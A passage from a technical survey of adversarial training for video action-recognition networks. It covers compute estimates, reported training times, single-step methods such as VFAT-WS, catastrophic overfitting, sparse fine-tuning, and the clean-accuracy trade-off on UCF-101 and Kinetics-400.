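For Swin-B on ImageNet, it is about $6.5\times10^{17}$. One epoch on video therefore takes 3.4 times as much computation as one on images, although a single clip takes 18 times as much as a single image. The ratio per epoch is smaller because ImageNet has more than five times as many training examples as Kinetics-400. For the other two pairs of networks, an epoch on Kinetics-400 takes 4.2 times as much computation as one on ImageNet (ResNet-18) and 2.1 times as much (ViT-B/16 and TimeSformer).

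An A100 can perform at most about 156 trillion multiply-adds per second at half precision. If training sustains 50 trillion, one adversarial epoch of Video Swin-B takes 12.4 hours on a single card, and 40 epochs take almost 21 days. Ordinary training for 40 epochs would take just under two days. With the work split perfectly across eight cards, the adversarial run would take about two and a half days. These times depend on the assumed speed, but the ratios between runs do not, provided the GPU is equally efficient on images and clips.

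### Measured training times

The best measurements for video come from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*. They trained three networks on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 for 40 epochs with a budget of 8/255. Their frames were 112 × 112, their batches held 60 clips, and they used NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory. Besides PGD-AT, they tested AAT, which varies the attack budget during training, and OUD, which adds a restoration network to the classifier. The times are in minutes:

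| Dataset | Network | PGD-AT | AAT | OUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 3D ResNet-18 | 102 | 130 | 229 |
| UCF-101 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 99 | 127 | 236 |
| UCF-101 | Video Swin | 372 | 411 | 518 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D ResNet-18 | 61 | 77 | 137 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 59 | 75 | 138 |
| HMDB-51 | Video Swin | 220 | 244 | 316 |

PGD-AT took about 3.6 times as long on Video Swin as on 3D ResNet-18 for both datasets. The choice of network affected training time more than the choice among these three methods, since even OUD took at most 2.4 times as long as PGD-AT on the same network.

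OUD added 127, 137 and 146 minutes to the three UCF-101 runs. These increases are nearly the same, as one would expect from an extra network whose running time doesn't depend on the classifier behind it. OUD more than doubled the time for the two 3D CNNs but added only 39% for Video Swin.

Kinfu and Vidal's AAT added 10% to 28% overhead. During training, it estimates how well the network withstands each of seven budgets, from 0 to 12/255. Each update of these estimates requires running the training data through the network once per budget, with an attack for every budget except zero. To limit the overhead, Kinfu and Vidal updated the estimates only every ten epochs. Updating them after every epoch would make the overhead much larger.

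Wang and colleagues don't report a time for ordinary training, so their results can't confirm the factor of K + 1. They also don't state the number of attack steps, frames per clip or GPUs, so their training times are more useful for comparing methods within their experiment than for comparing them with other work.

Training time on UCF-101 gives a rough check on the estimate for Kinetics-400. PGD-AT with Video Swin took 9.3 minutes per epoch on UCF-101. Kinetics-400 has about 25 times as many training videos as the usual UCF-101 training split, and frames of 224 × 224 have four times as many pixels. Multiplying the UCF-101 time by 100 gives about 15.5 hours per epoch, or 26 days for 40 epochs. The time per epoch is close to the 12.4 hours calculated above, but the agreement may be partly luck because the settings that Wang and colleagues leave out could differ from those in the calculation.

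A researcher can therefore train a robust classifier on UCF-101 in an afternoon, while the same method on Kinetics-400 at its usual resolution would take weeks on similar hardware. Searching over several perturbation budgets, step sizes and random seeds multiplies the training time further.

### Adversarial training at larger scale

Published work on adversarial training against pixel perturbations appears to have used only the small datasets. Kinfu and Vidal trained adversarially only on UCF-101. Song and colleagues included adversarial training as a baseline on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and cited the cost of retraining as a reason to look for other defences. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also objected to this cost and linked it to the small amount of research on adversarial training for video.

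The 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues also reflects the lack of large robust models. It covers 30 classifiers and tests a subset of them on Kinetics-400, but lists none that were adversarially trained. All ten defences in the benchmark alter the input before classification.

The closest work on Kinetics uses a different kind of perturbation. In *Adversarial Augmentation Training Makes Action Recognition Models More Robust*, Kim, Gowda and colleagues (2024) adjust the settings of ordinary image transformations to make each training video harder to classify. They trained on 3,445 videos from HMDB-51 or 8,935 from UCF-101 and used Kinetics-400 only for testing. Their method optimises far fewer values than PGD, but computing the gradient doesn't take much less work, because it still requires a backward pass through the whole classifier.

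Perturbing a video's features instead of its pixels reduces computation. *Enhancing Transformer for Video Understanding Using Gated Multi-Level Attention* (2021) represents each frame by a list of features and perturbs those. If another network has already computed the features and stays fixed, the attack only has to run through the smaller network that classifies them. But a faint pixel perturbation can change the features much more than training allowed for, so this method doesn't replace PGD-AT as a defence against pixel attacks.

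By 2019, image researchers had moved beyond small datasets. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained large networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, not robustness to attack, and their largest network reached 85.5% accuracy without extra data. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, observe that the most robust image models are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets.

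WideResNet-70-16, a network used by several leading CIFAR-10 models, needs 38.7 billion multiply-adds for a single 32 × 32 picture. That is nearly as many as torchvision's 3D ResNet-18 needs for a clip with 196 times as many values. Training WideResNet-70-16 with ten-step PGD for the equivalent of 2,000 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 100 million pictures counting repeats, would take about $1.3\times10^{20}$ multiply-adds. Forty adversarial epochs of Video Swin-B on Kinetics-400 would take about $0.9\times10^{20}$, or 70% of that.

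The longest PGD-AT run by Wang and colleagues took 372 minutes and used far less computation than the WideResNet total. In that time, one RTX A6000 running constantly at its half-precision peak could perform about $1.7\times10^{18}$ multiply-adds, around a seventieth of that total. They may have used several GPUs, which would raise the estimate, but no real run reaches the peak, which lowers it.

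By this estimate, many academic groups can't afford an adversarial run on Kinetics-400, but image researchers already spend that much on training with much smaller inputs. Cost probably explains why the video experiments are small, but it doesn't rule out larger ones.

Nobody yet knows how much robustness such a run would add. For images, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fits curves that relate a training budget to the best model size and amount of data. Fitting similar curves for video would take many training runs, each requiring the computation described above. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. If this also holds for video, moving from UCF-101 to Kinetics-400 would increase computation much faster than robust accuracy.

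## Cheaper training with single-step attacks

Most of the computation in PGD-AT goes into the attack, so the simplest way to reduce it is to take fewer attack steps. With one step instead of ten, a batch needs two forward-backward passes instead of 11. Image researchers tried single-step adversarial training early on but dismissed it for years because networks trained to resist FGSM still failed against PGD. Two papers from 2019 and 2020 revived the method for images, and researchers applied it to video in 2025.

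### Free and fast adversarial training

A single backward pass can compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels. PGD-AT uses only the pixel gradients in its attack steps and only the weight gradients in its update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use both from every pass, updating the weights and moving the perturbation by a step of size ε. One step is a weak attack, so they train on each batch m times in a row to build up the perturbation, which they carry over as the starting point for the next batch. They divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same as in ordinary training.

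On CIFAR-10, free adversarial training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD-AT took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8%, with slightly higher clean accuracy (87.3% compared with 86.0%). Training a robust ImageNet classifier with the free method took about two days on four GPUs, whereas two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs. Researchers still use free adversarial training as a faster substitute for PGD-AT, for instance in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

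Repeating batches would also save decoding time on video, because the software would decode each clip only once for every m updates. However, the training data would be less varied. In a 40-epoch run with m = 8, the network would train on five selections of frames and crops from each video instead of 40.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free adversarial training worked mainly because its perturbations did not start from zero. They therefore started FGSM from random noise within the perturbation budget, took one step and projected the result back into the budget. This takes two passes per batch but needs far fewer epochs than the free method. Time per epoch on CIFAR-10 was nearly proportional to the number of passes. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free adversarial training, 25.4 with the single-step method and 104.9 with seven-step PGD, a ratio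 of 1 to 1.9 to 8.

The method turned out to be very sensitive to the start and the step size. These are their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, under a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts:

| Training attack | Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Zero | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step | Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step | Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
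| One step | Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as just as effective as PGD-AT, which is true compared with the PGD-AT results published at the time. But when they trained both with the same faster schedule, seven-step PGD was 4.6 percentage points more robust and took 68.8 minutes, compared with 12.2 for single-step training.

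### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term that Wong and colleagues introduced. The network trains normally for some time and then, within a few updates, loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the collapse after 19 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it happens around epoch 13, and accuracy under FGSM jumps as accuracy under PGD falls. The network has overfitted to the weak attack rather than to the training images. The collapse does not show in clean accuracy, since both collapsed networks in the table classify about 85% of unaltered images correctly.

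An example with one colour value shows how this can happen. With a budget of 8, the loss might be 0.5 at the original value, rise to a peak of 3 at +4 and fall to 0.3 at +8. The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM jumps straight to +8, where the loss is only 0.3. PGD with steps of 2 climbs to +4 and stays near the peak. Training on the value at +8 does not lower the peak at +4. The single-step training loss can therefore fall either because the network becomes robust over the whole budget or because its loss surface bends so that a long step overshoots the harmful region.

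Plots of the decision boundary in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) fit this account. They show an FGSM-trained network that withstands the largest perturbation in the attack direction but fails under smaller ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it, as at +8 in the example above. Penalising such examples during training prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation.

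Wong and colleagues propose that a random start helps because the training perturbations have to cover the whole budget, not just its limits. With ε = 8, a step of 8 from zero puts every value at +8 or −8 (unless its gradient is zero). From a random start, a step of 8 puts only half the values at the limit, and a step of 10 puts 62.5% there. A step of 16 puts all of them there, wherever they start. Training collapsed only in the two settings that leave no intermediate values.

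Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because step length also matters. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) finds that FGSM training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. The initial gradient is still a fairly good guide over a short step, but the resulting attack is weaker. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) tests step length in ATTA, a method that reuses earlier perturbations as starting points. Longer steps raised robust accuracy up to a point, after which it fell to nearly zero. Images with large gradients caused this collapse. At a budget of 12/255 and steps of 15/255 or 18/255, training only on those images led to a collapse, while training only on images with small gradients did not. The 2022 paper therefore adapts the step size to each image.

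The data also play a part. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse by adding features to the images that help ordinary classification but are not enough for robust classification. They called the mechanism poorly understood, and image researchers are still studying it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that the collapse works like a backdoor, a hidden pattern that controls a network's output. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), with the same two first authors, adjusts the training signal for each image according to how the network currently classifies it. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, another recent approach, measures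 how far each image lies from the decision boundary, on the grounds that distant images add computation but little robustness.

Some of these remedies would be awkward to use on video. Methods such as ATTA store a perturbation for every training example. At one byte per value, this takes about 5.7 GB for 16-frame, 112 × 112 clips from the 9,537 training videos of UCF-101, and about 1.2 TB for 32-frame, 224 × 224 clips from Kinetics-400. A stored perturbation would also no longer match the clip if training used different frames or a different crop from the same video.

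The safest precaution, which takes little compute on any kind of data, is to run PGD on a small batch during training and stop when accuracy under the attack collapses. With this check, the two settings that had failed for Wong and colleagues reached 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy, although clean accuracy was only about 71% because training ended early.

### How VFAT-WS alters the clips

Wang and colleagues describe their method, VFAT-WS (Video Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong consistency), as the first fast adversarial training method for video. It combines a one-step attack from a random start, two ways of altering the training clips, and a loss that penalises inconsistent predictions.

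The milder alteration, TF-AUG, separates each frame into coarse and fine content. A Gaussian filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its k × k neighbourhood, which keeps the broad shapes and colours, or low frequencies. Subtracting this blurred frame from the original leaves the edges, texture and noise, or high frequencies. TF-AUG then takes the fine content from N frames away, so that frame t becomes

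$$\tilde{x}_t = G_k * x_t + \big(x_{t+N} - G_k * x_{t+N}\big)$$

where $G_k * x_t$ is the blurred frame. Wang and colleagues obtained the best results with N = 6 and k = 3. A filter of that size removes only the finest detail. In a common version the central weight is 1/4, so a pixel 40 levels brighter than its surroundings is 10 levels brighter after blurring, and the other 30 levels belong to the fine content.

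If the camera and the scene are still, the fine detail of a frame six positions later fits the current frame almost perfectly, so the clip hardly changes. When an arm moves, the edges from its later position appear over the colours of its current one. TF-AUG therefore mainly alters the moving parts of the picture, or all of it if the camera moves, as it often does in UCF-101. Wang and colleagues want the network to depend less on fine detail, which they consider unstable under attack, and more on coarse content, which they consider more closely tied to the label.

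The stronger alteration, STF-AUG, uses a larger shift and a larger filter, then mixes in material from another video. It does this with 3D CutMixUp, which combines pasting a block from another clip with blending two clips. Of the five mixing operations tested, 3D CutMixUp gave the highest robust accuracy, about 32%, compared with 31% for pasting alone (3D CutMix) and about 29% for the other three.

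The description lacks some details needed to reproduce the method. The formulas need two shifts and two filter sizes, one pair for each alteration, but Wang and colleagues give only one value each for N and k. They also write that the mixing acts on the fine content, but their formula applies it to the whole altered clip.

### The attack and the loss

Let $X_w$ be the weakly altered clip and $X_s$ the strongly altered one. The method draws random noise for each, computes one gradient, and takes one signed step followed by the projection, giving the perturbations $\delta_w$ and $\delta_s$. The printed formula uses the noise to compute the gradient but does not add it to the step. This is probably a notation error, but it matters for a reimplementation. If the noise were not added, every value would move by the same amount, and a step of ε or more would put them all at the limit. The same pattern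 preceded both collapses in the CIFAR-10 table.

The network then classifies three clips: $X_w$, $X_w+\delta_w$ and $X_s+\delta_s$. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda\,\big(L_{\text{weak}} + \mu L_{\text{strong}}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}}$$

$$L_{\text{weak}} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(F(X_w+\delta_w),\,F(X_w)\big), \qquad L_{\text{strong}} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(F(X_s+\delta_s),\,F(X_w)\big)$$

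with averages taken over the batch. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss on the weakly altered clip, with and without its perturbation. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two lists of class probabilities P and Q:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_{c} P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12\sum_{c} Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is zero when the two predictions agree completely and at most log 2, or about 0.69. The strongly altered clip affects the loss only through this comparison, which is useful because a clip that contains part of another video no longer has one clearly correct label.

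With λ = μ = 0.8, the weights are 0.8 for the weak comparison, 0.64 for the strong one and 0.2 for classification. The classification loss matters more than its weight suggests. At the start of training, a network that gives all 101 classes equal probability has a classification loss of log 101, or about 4.6, but both divergences are zero because its predictions for the three clips are the same. Without the classification term, the network could keep making these predictions, since the divergences can't go any lower.

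Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence with another measure of agreement reduced robust accuracy from about 32% to 30% with Kullback-Leibler divergence and 28% with cosine similarity. Comparing the predictions with those for the unaltered clip, instead of the weakly altered one, also gave about 30%. These differences are small, each rests on a single comparison, and all come from one network on one dataset.

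### Results on UCF-101

Wang and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with budgets from 10/255 to 16/255, using versions of PGD and AutoAttack. Robust accuracy sometimes exceeds clean accuracy under their PGD attack, so the AutoAttack results are better for comparison. VFAT-S is a simpler version of the method that uses STF-AUG and the one-step attack.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 10/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
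|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 51.10% | 2.42% | 0.77% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 42.53% | 30.44% | 24.51% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-S | 45.27% | 34.29% | 28.57% |
| 3D ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.51% | 35.71% | 31.32% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 50.44% | 6.15% | 1.98% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 40.00% | 24.29% | 16.70% |
| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | VFAT-S | 44.73% | 31.65% | 25.71% |
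| 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | VFAT-WS | 44.18% | 39.23% | 37.58% |
| Video Swin | Ordinary | 59.89% | 3.30% | 1.98% |
| Video Swin | PGD-AT | 40.22% | 27.14% | 22.09% |
| Video Swin | VFAT-S | 63.66% | 33.96% | 23.74% |
| Video Swin | VFAT-WS | 61.65% | 46.15% | 37.25% |

VFAT-WS has the highest robust accuracy on all three networks. At 16/255, its lead over the best multi-step method (PGD-AT, AAT or OUD) is 5.2 points on 3D ResNet-18, 15.9 on the pre-activation version and 15.2 on Video Swin. It also leads when accuracy is averaged across nine other attacks, including adversarial borders, frame saliency and the sparse attack. It averages 36.57% on 3D ResNet-18, compared with 32.58% for PGD-AT, and 41.46% on Video Swin, compared with 31.93% for PGD-AT. The printed average of 37.03% for VFAT-S on the pre-activation network is wrong, as the nine results average 31.89%.

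Small differences in these results could be sampling error. Nearly all the UCF-101 percentages are multiples of 1/910, which suggests a test set of 910 videos instead of the usual 3,783. With a set that size, one percentage point is about nine videos, and a figure near 40% has a standard error of 1.6 points. VFAT-WS beats VFAT-S by 13 videos on 3D ResNet-18 at 10/255. The VFAT-WS leads of 15 points or more are far too large to be sampling error.

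An ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time, shows where the robustness comes from on 3D ResNet-18. The figures are approximate and give accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% |
| TF-AUG without an attack | 4.7% |
| One-step PGD | 20% |
| One-step PGD with TF-AUG (VFAT-W) | 27% |
| VFAT-WS | 32% |

The one-step attack accounts for most of the gain, but by itself it remains below multi-step PGD-AT, which reaches 24.5% on the same network. Adding TF-AUG raises it above PGD-AT, but this ranking may depend on the attack. Wang and colleagues report that VFAT-WS scores 7.47 points higher than VFAT-W under PGD. If they used the same PGD attack as in their main comparison, VFAT-W reaches about 33.5%, below PGD-AT's 38.2%.

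The 20% for one-step PGD also indicates that plain single-step training did not collapse in this experiment, because a collapsed network would be close to zero under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues conclude from a plot of robust accuracy during training that their method reduces overfitting. But they measure it with FGSM, and accuracy under FGSM rises when catastrophic overfitting sets in. Their plot can show robust overfitting, the slow decline of robust accuracy on test data, but it can't rule out a temporary collapse. Anyone training on a new dataset or with a larger budget should monitor accuracy under multi-step PGD instead.

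### How much time it saves

The reported training times agree well with a simple count of passes. VFAT-WS needs one attack pass for each of the two altered clips and three more for the update, which makes five. VFAT-S needs one attack pass and, if it trains on the altered clip with and without the perturbation, two for the update. Dividing the times for 40 epochs by these counts gives nearly the same time per pass for both methods:

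| Dataset | Network | VFAT-S (minutes) | Divided by 3 | VFAT-WS (minutes) | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 3D ResNet-18 | 24 | 8.0 | 40 | 8.0 |
| UCF-101 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 23 | 7.7 | 40 | 8.0 |
| UCF-101 | Video Swin | 72 | 24.0 | 115 | 23.0 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D ResNet-18 | 14 | 4.7 | 24 | 4.8 |
| HMDB-51 | 3D Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 14 | 4.7 | 24 | 4.8 |
| HMDB-51 | Video Swin | 43 | 14.3 | 69 | 13.8 |

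Ordinary training of 3D ResNet-18 on UCF-101 should therefore take about eight minutes, and plain one-step adversarial training about 16 minutes. PGD-AT took 102 minutes, which is 12 or 13 times the estimate for ordinary training. On Video Swin it took 372 minutes, about 16 times the estimate for ordinary training of that model. Both ratios suggest that PGD-AT used ten or more attack steps.

The reported training speedup of nearly 490% for VFAT-WS is relative to OUD, the slowest baseline, which took 236 minutes on the pre-activation network against 40 for VFAT-WS. PGD-AT, the standard form of adversarial training, took 99 minutes, so VFAT-WS is about 2.5 times as fast as PGD-AT on that network. It is 3.2 times as fast on Video Swin. VFAT-S is 4.3 times as fast as PGD-AT on 3D ResNet-18 and 5.2 times as fast on Video Swin. All these ratios would be smaller if PGD-AT had used fewer steps. With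 four steps, it would need five passes, the same as VFAT-WS.

The saving would matter more at larger scale. Training Video Swin-B on Kinetics-400 for 40 adversarial epochs on one A100 would take almost 21 days with ten-step PGD, about nine and a half days with the five passes of VFAT-WS, and under four days with plain one-step training. However, VFAT-WS needs more memory than PGD-AT. Its consistency losses compare the predictions for three clips, so a straightforward implementation has to keep the activations of all three until the backward pass. For a batch of 60 short clips on 3D ResNet-18, this raises the minimum memory from about 5 GB to 15 GB.

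### How much of the gain comes from augmentation

PGD-AT lowered Video Swin's clean accuracy on UCF-101 by almost 20 points, while VFAT-S raised it from 59.89% to 63.66%. The increase amounts to only about 34 more videos classified correctly and may be partly chance, but chance does not explain how VFAT-S avoided a 20-point loss. The obvious explanation is augmentation, which varies the training data so that a network cannot memorise it. UCF-101 has few videos, and they are repetitive, but TF-AUG and STF-AUG produce new versions of every clip.

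More varied data could also improve these networks a lot. After ordinary training, 3D ResNet-18 classified 51.10% of the test videos correctly. Kinfu and Vidal's larger 3D CNN, which was pretrained on Kinetics-700, reached 92.3%. Wang and colleagues' networks probably had little or no pretraining, which is when augmentation helps most.

Higher clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy even if the network resists attacks no better, since an attack can only overturn correct predictions. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy partly separates the two effects. Under AutoAttack at 16/255, Video Swin keeps 55% of its correct predictions after PGD-AT but only 37% after VFAT-S. VFAT-S's slightly higher robust accuracy on this network therefore comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy. VFAT-WS keeps 60%, so the consistency losses seem to add resistance. On 3D ResNet-18, the shares are 58%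 for PGD-AT, 63% for VFAT-S and 70% for VFAT-WS, so both augmentation and the consistency losses seem to add resistance on that network.

Wang and colleagues used the same inner attack for all methods but don't say that the baselines used TF-AUG, STF-AUG or any comparable augmentation. The ablation doesn't include ordinary training with STF-AUG or multi-step PGD-AT with STF-AUG, two runs that would largely settle how much of VFAT-WS's advantage comes from augmentation. It does include TF-AUG without an attack, which shows that augmentation alone gives very little robustness, but not how much it would add to PGD-AT. If PGD-AT gained the seven points that TF-AUG adds to the one-step attack, it would reach about 31% on 3D ResNet-18, level with VFAT-WS.

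The evidence for single-step training on video therefore comes from one group's preprint, first posted in April 2025. It supports the claim that training with a one-step attack can produce a video classifier with substantial measured robustness in a fraction of the usual time, but it doesn't establish that single-step training is better than multi-step training.

### Updating only some of the weights

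Training fewer weights is another way to reduce computation. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network and keeps most of it fixed. The best-known version, LoRA, keeps all the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes SAFT, which trains only about 5% of the original weights. To choose them, SAFT runs one epoch of adversarial training, adds up the size of each weight's gradient, and selects the weights with the largest totals. It then resets all the other weights to their pretrained values and freezes them.

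On CIFAR-10 with the image Transformer ViT-B, SAFT reached 41.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.16% when training all the weights and 38.63% with LoRA. Clean accuracy was 82.55% with SAFT, 85.04% with full training and 79.51% with LoRA. On the more difficult TinyImageNet dataset, LoRA dropped to 4.89% under AutoAttack, while SAFT reached 14.34%, close to full training's 14.92%. On Swin-B, the image counterpart of Video Swin-B, SAFT trailed full training by 2.7 points under AutoAttack and 4.6 points in clean accuracy.

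SAFT saves memory but almost no time. A training step took 1.114 seconds, compared with 1.118 for full training and 1.629 for LoRA, and peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. Freezing weights can't speed up the attack, because the gradient still has to pass through every layer to reach the pixels. With an efficient ten-step attack, a batch takes 23 units of computation, and even skipping every weight gradient in the update would save only one of them.

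Wang, Ding and Wang tested SAFT only on still images. On video, the memory saving would be a smaller share of the total, because it depends on the number of weights, while the memory needed for activations grows with the size of the clip. A saving of 1 GB is small compared with the 41 GB that 3D ResNet-18 needs for a batch of 60 clips of 32 frames at 224 × 224. SAFT could still be useful for adapting a large pretrained video Transformer to a small dataset such as UCF-101, since limiting the trainable weights may reduce robust overfitting. To save time as well, SAFT would need a faster attack, and it can use any attack to generate the training clips.

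## How much clean accuracy is lost, and why

On UCF-101, Kinfu and Vidal found that plain PGD-AT with a fixed budget lowered clean accuracy by at least 19 percentage points. After ordinary fine-tuning, their pretrained 3D ResNeXt-101 classified 92.3% of the unaltered test videos correctly, but only 2.38% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training with the budget and step size both set to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 28 points, to 64.1%, and raised robust accuracy by 21 points, to 23.3%.

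Kinfu and Vidal also trained with other budgets and step sizes. Their test attacks always use the best step size for the budget, which is about 1.8/255 for a budget of 8/255.

| Training budget | Training step | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
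| 8/255 | 0.9/255 | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| 8/255 | 1.8/255 | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| 12/255 | 12/255 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Three of the adversarially trained networks have between 64% and 73% clean accuracy, and the least accurate of them is the most robust at 8/255, which is the usual trade-off. The other two, trained with the best step size or the largest budget, have about half as much clean accuracy and are also less robust at 4/255 and 8/255, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

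### Do strong attacks make poor training data?

Kinfu and Vidal conclude that training on optimal attacks leads to a weak defence. They also state that a smaller training budget gives a more robust network, but their results only partly support this. When the step size equals the budget, a network trained at 4/255 is less accurate against 8/255 attacks than one trained at 8/255 (19.9% compared with 23.3%). Against 4/255 attacks, the network trained at 4/255 is more accurate by only 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.8 points on 3,783 test videos.

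Training with steps of 0.9/255 may also have used less than the full budget listed in the table. An attack that starts from zero needs nine such steps to reach the limit of 8/255. Kinfu and Vidal don't give the number of attack steps they used in training, but with fewer than nine the attack could not have reached that limit. This would fit the network's results, which are within three points of those for a budget of 4/255 at every test strength.

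Other experiments contradict the general claim that strong attacks make poor training data. Wang and colleagues found that multi-step PGD-AT gave 3D ResNet-18 higher robust accuracy than plain one-step training, and Wong and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10. So the poor result with the best step size needs an explanation specific to Kinfu and Vidal's setup.

One possible explanation is optimisation failure, where the network never learns the task because the attack is too strong from the start. Another is overfitting, where the network learns to classify the attacked training videos but not new ones. Accuracy on attacked training videos would distinguish the two, since it would be low in the first case and high in the second. Kinfu and Vidal don't report this accuracy for the runs in the table.

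*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for optimisation failure. They took six image networks with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuned them adversarially on five datasets. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with an attack budget of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech (pictures of varied objects), epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Longer delays came with larger losses of clean accuracy (correlation above 90%).

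Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts without an attack, raises the budget linearly to its target and then keeps it there. These are the results for Swin, the image Transformer on which Video Swin is based, with a target of 4/255:

| Dataset | Fixed budget: clean | Fixed budget: robust | Scheduled: clean | Scheduled: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.70% | 4.80% | 73.80% | 32.00% |
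| Caltech | 79.97% | 57.16% | 85.43% | 56.39% |
| Cars | 60.20% | 29.70% | 84.70% | 43.20% |
| Cub (birds) | 72.25% | 41.87% | 82.29% | 41.61% |
| Dogs | 61.89% | 26.89% | 72.70% | 24.32% |

On Aircraft and Cars, a fixed perturbation budget gave lower clean accuracy and lower robustness than a scheduled one, like the two poor runs on UCF-101. Starting with weaker attacks and building up to the same final strength recovered most of the lost accuracy. On Dogs, this schedule raised clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robustness by 2.6 points, so a trade-off remains even when training goes well.

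Kinfu and Vidal's network was in a similar position, because its pretraining on Kinetics-700 included no attacks, so optimisation failure is a plausible cause of the poor runs. It also explains why training with a coarser attack could work better. When the step equals the budget, a perturbation value that starts at zero can only be −8, 0 or +8 (in units of 1/255), so the attack cannot reach the intermediate values that a well-tuned one would find.

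### Adaptive and curriculum training

Kinfu and Vidal proposed two methods that vary the budget during training. Adaptive adversarial training (AAT) draws a budget at random for each batch from the set 0, 2, 4, …, 12 (in units of 1/255). The probability of each budget depends on how badly the current network copes with it:

$$P(\epsilon_i) = \frac{\sum_{n} L\big(F(X_n+\delta_n^{i};\theta),y_n\big)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{n} L\big(F(X_n+\delta_n^{j};\theta),y_n\big)}$$

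Here $\delta_n^i$ is the attack on video n with budget $\epsilon_i$, and the sums over n include all the training videos. With just three budgets, whose average losses were 1, 3 and 4, AAT would choose them with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2.

The rule favours large budgets. Any perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a well-tuned attack should cause at least as high a loss at the larger budget. The probabilities then rise with the budget, and the average budget is at least 6/255, the average under equal probabilities. As the network becomes robust to small perturbations, the probabilities shift further towards large budgets.

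Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) follows a fixed order instead, raising the budget from 0 to 12/255 as training proceeds. Kinfu and Vidal also tested the reverse order. All the runs below use a step size equal to the budget:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
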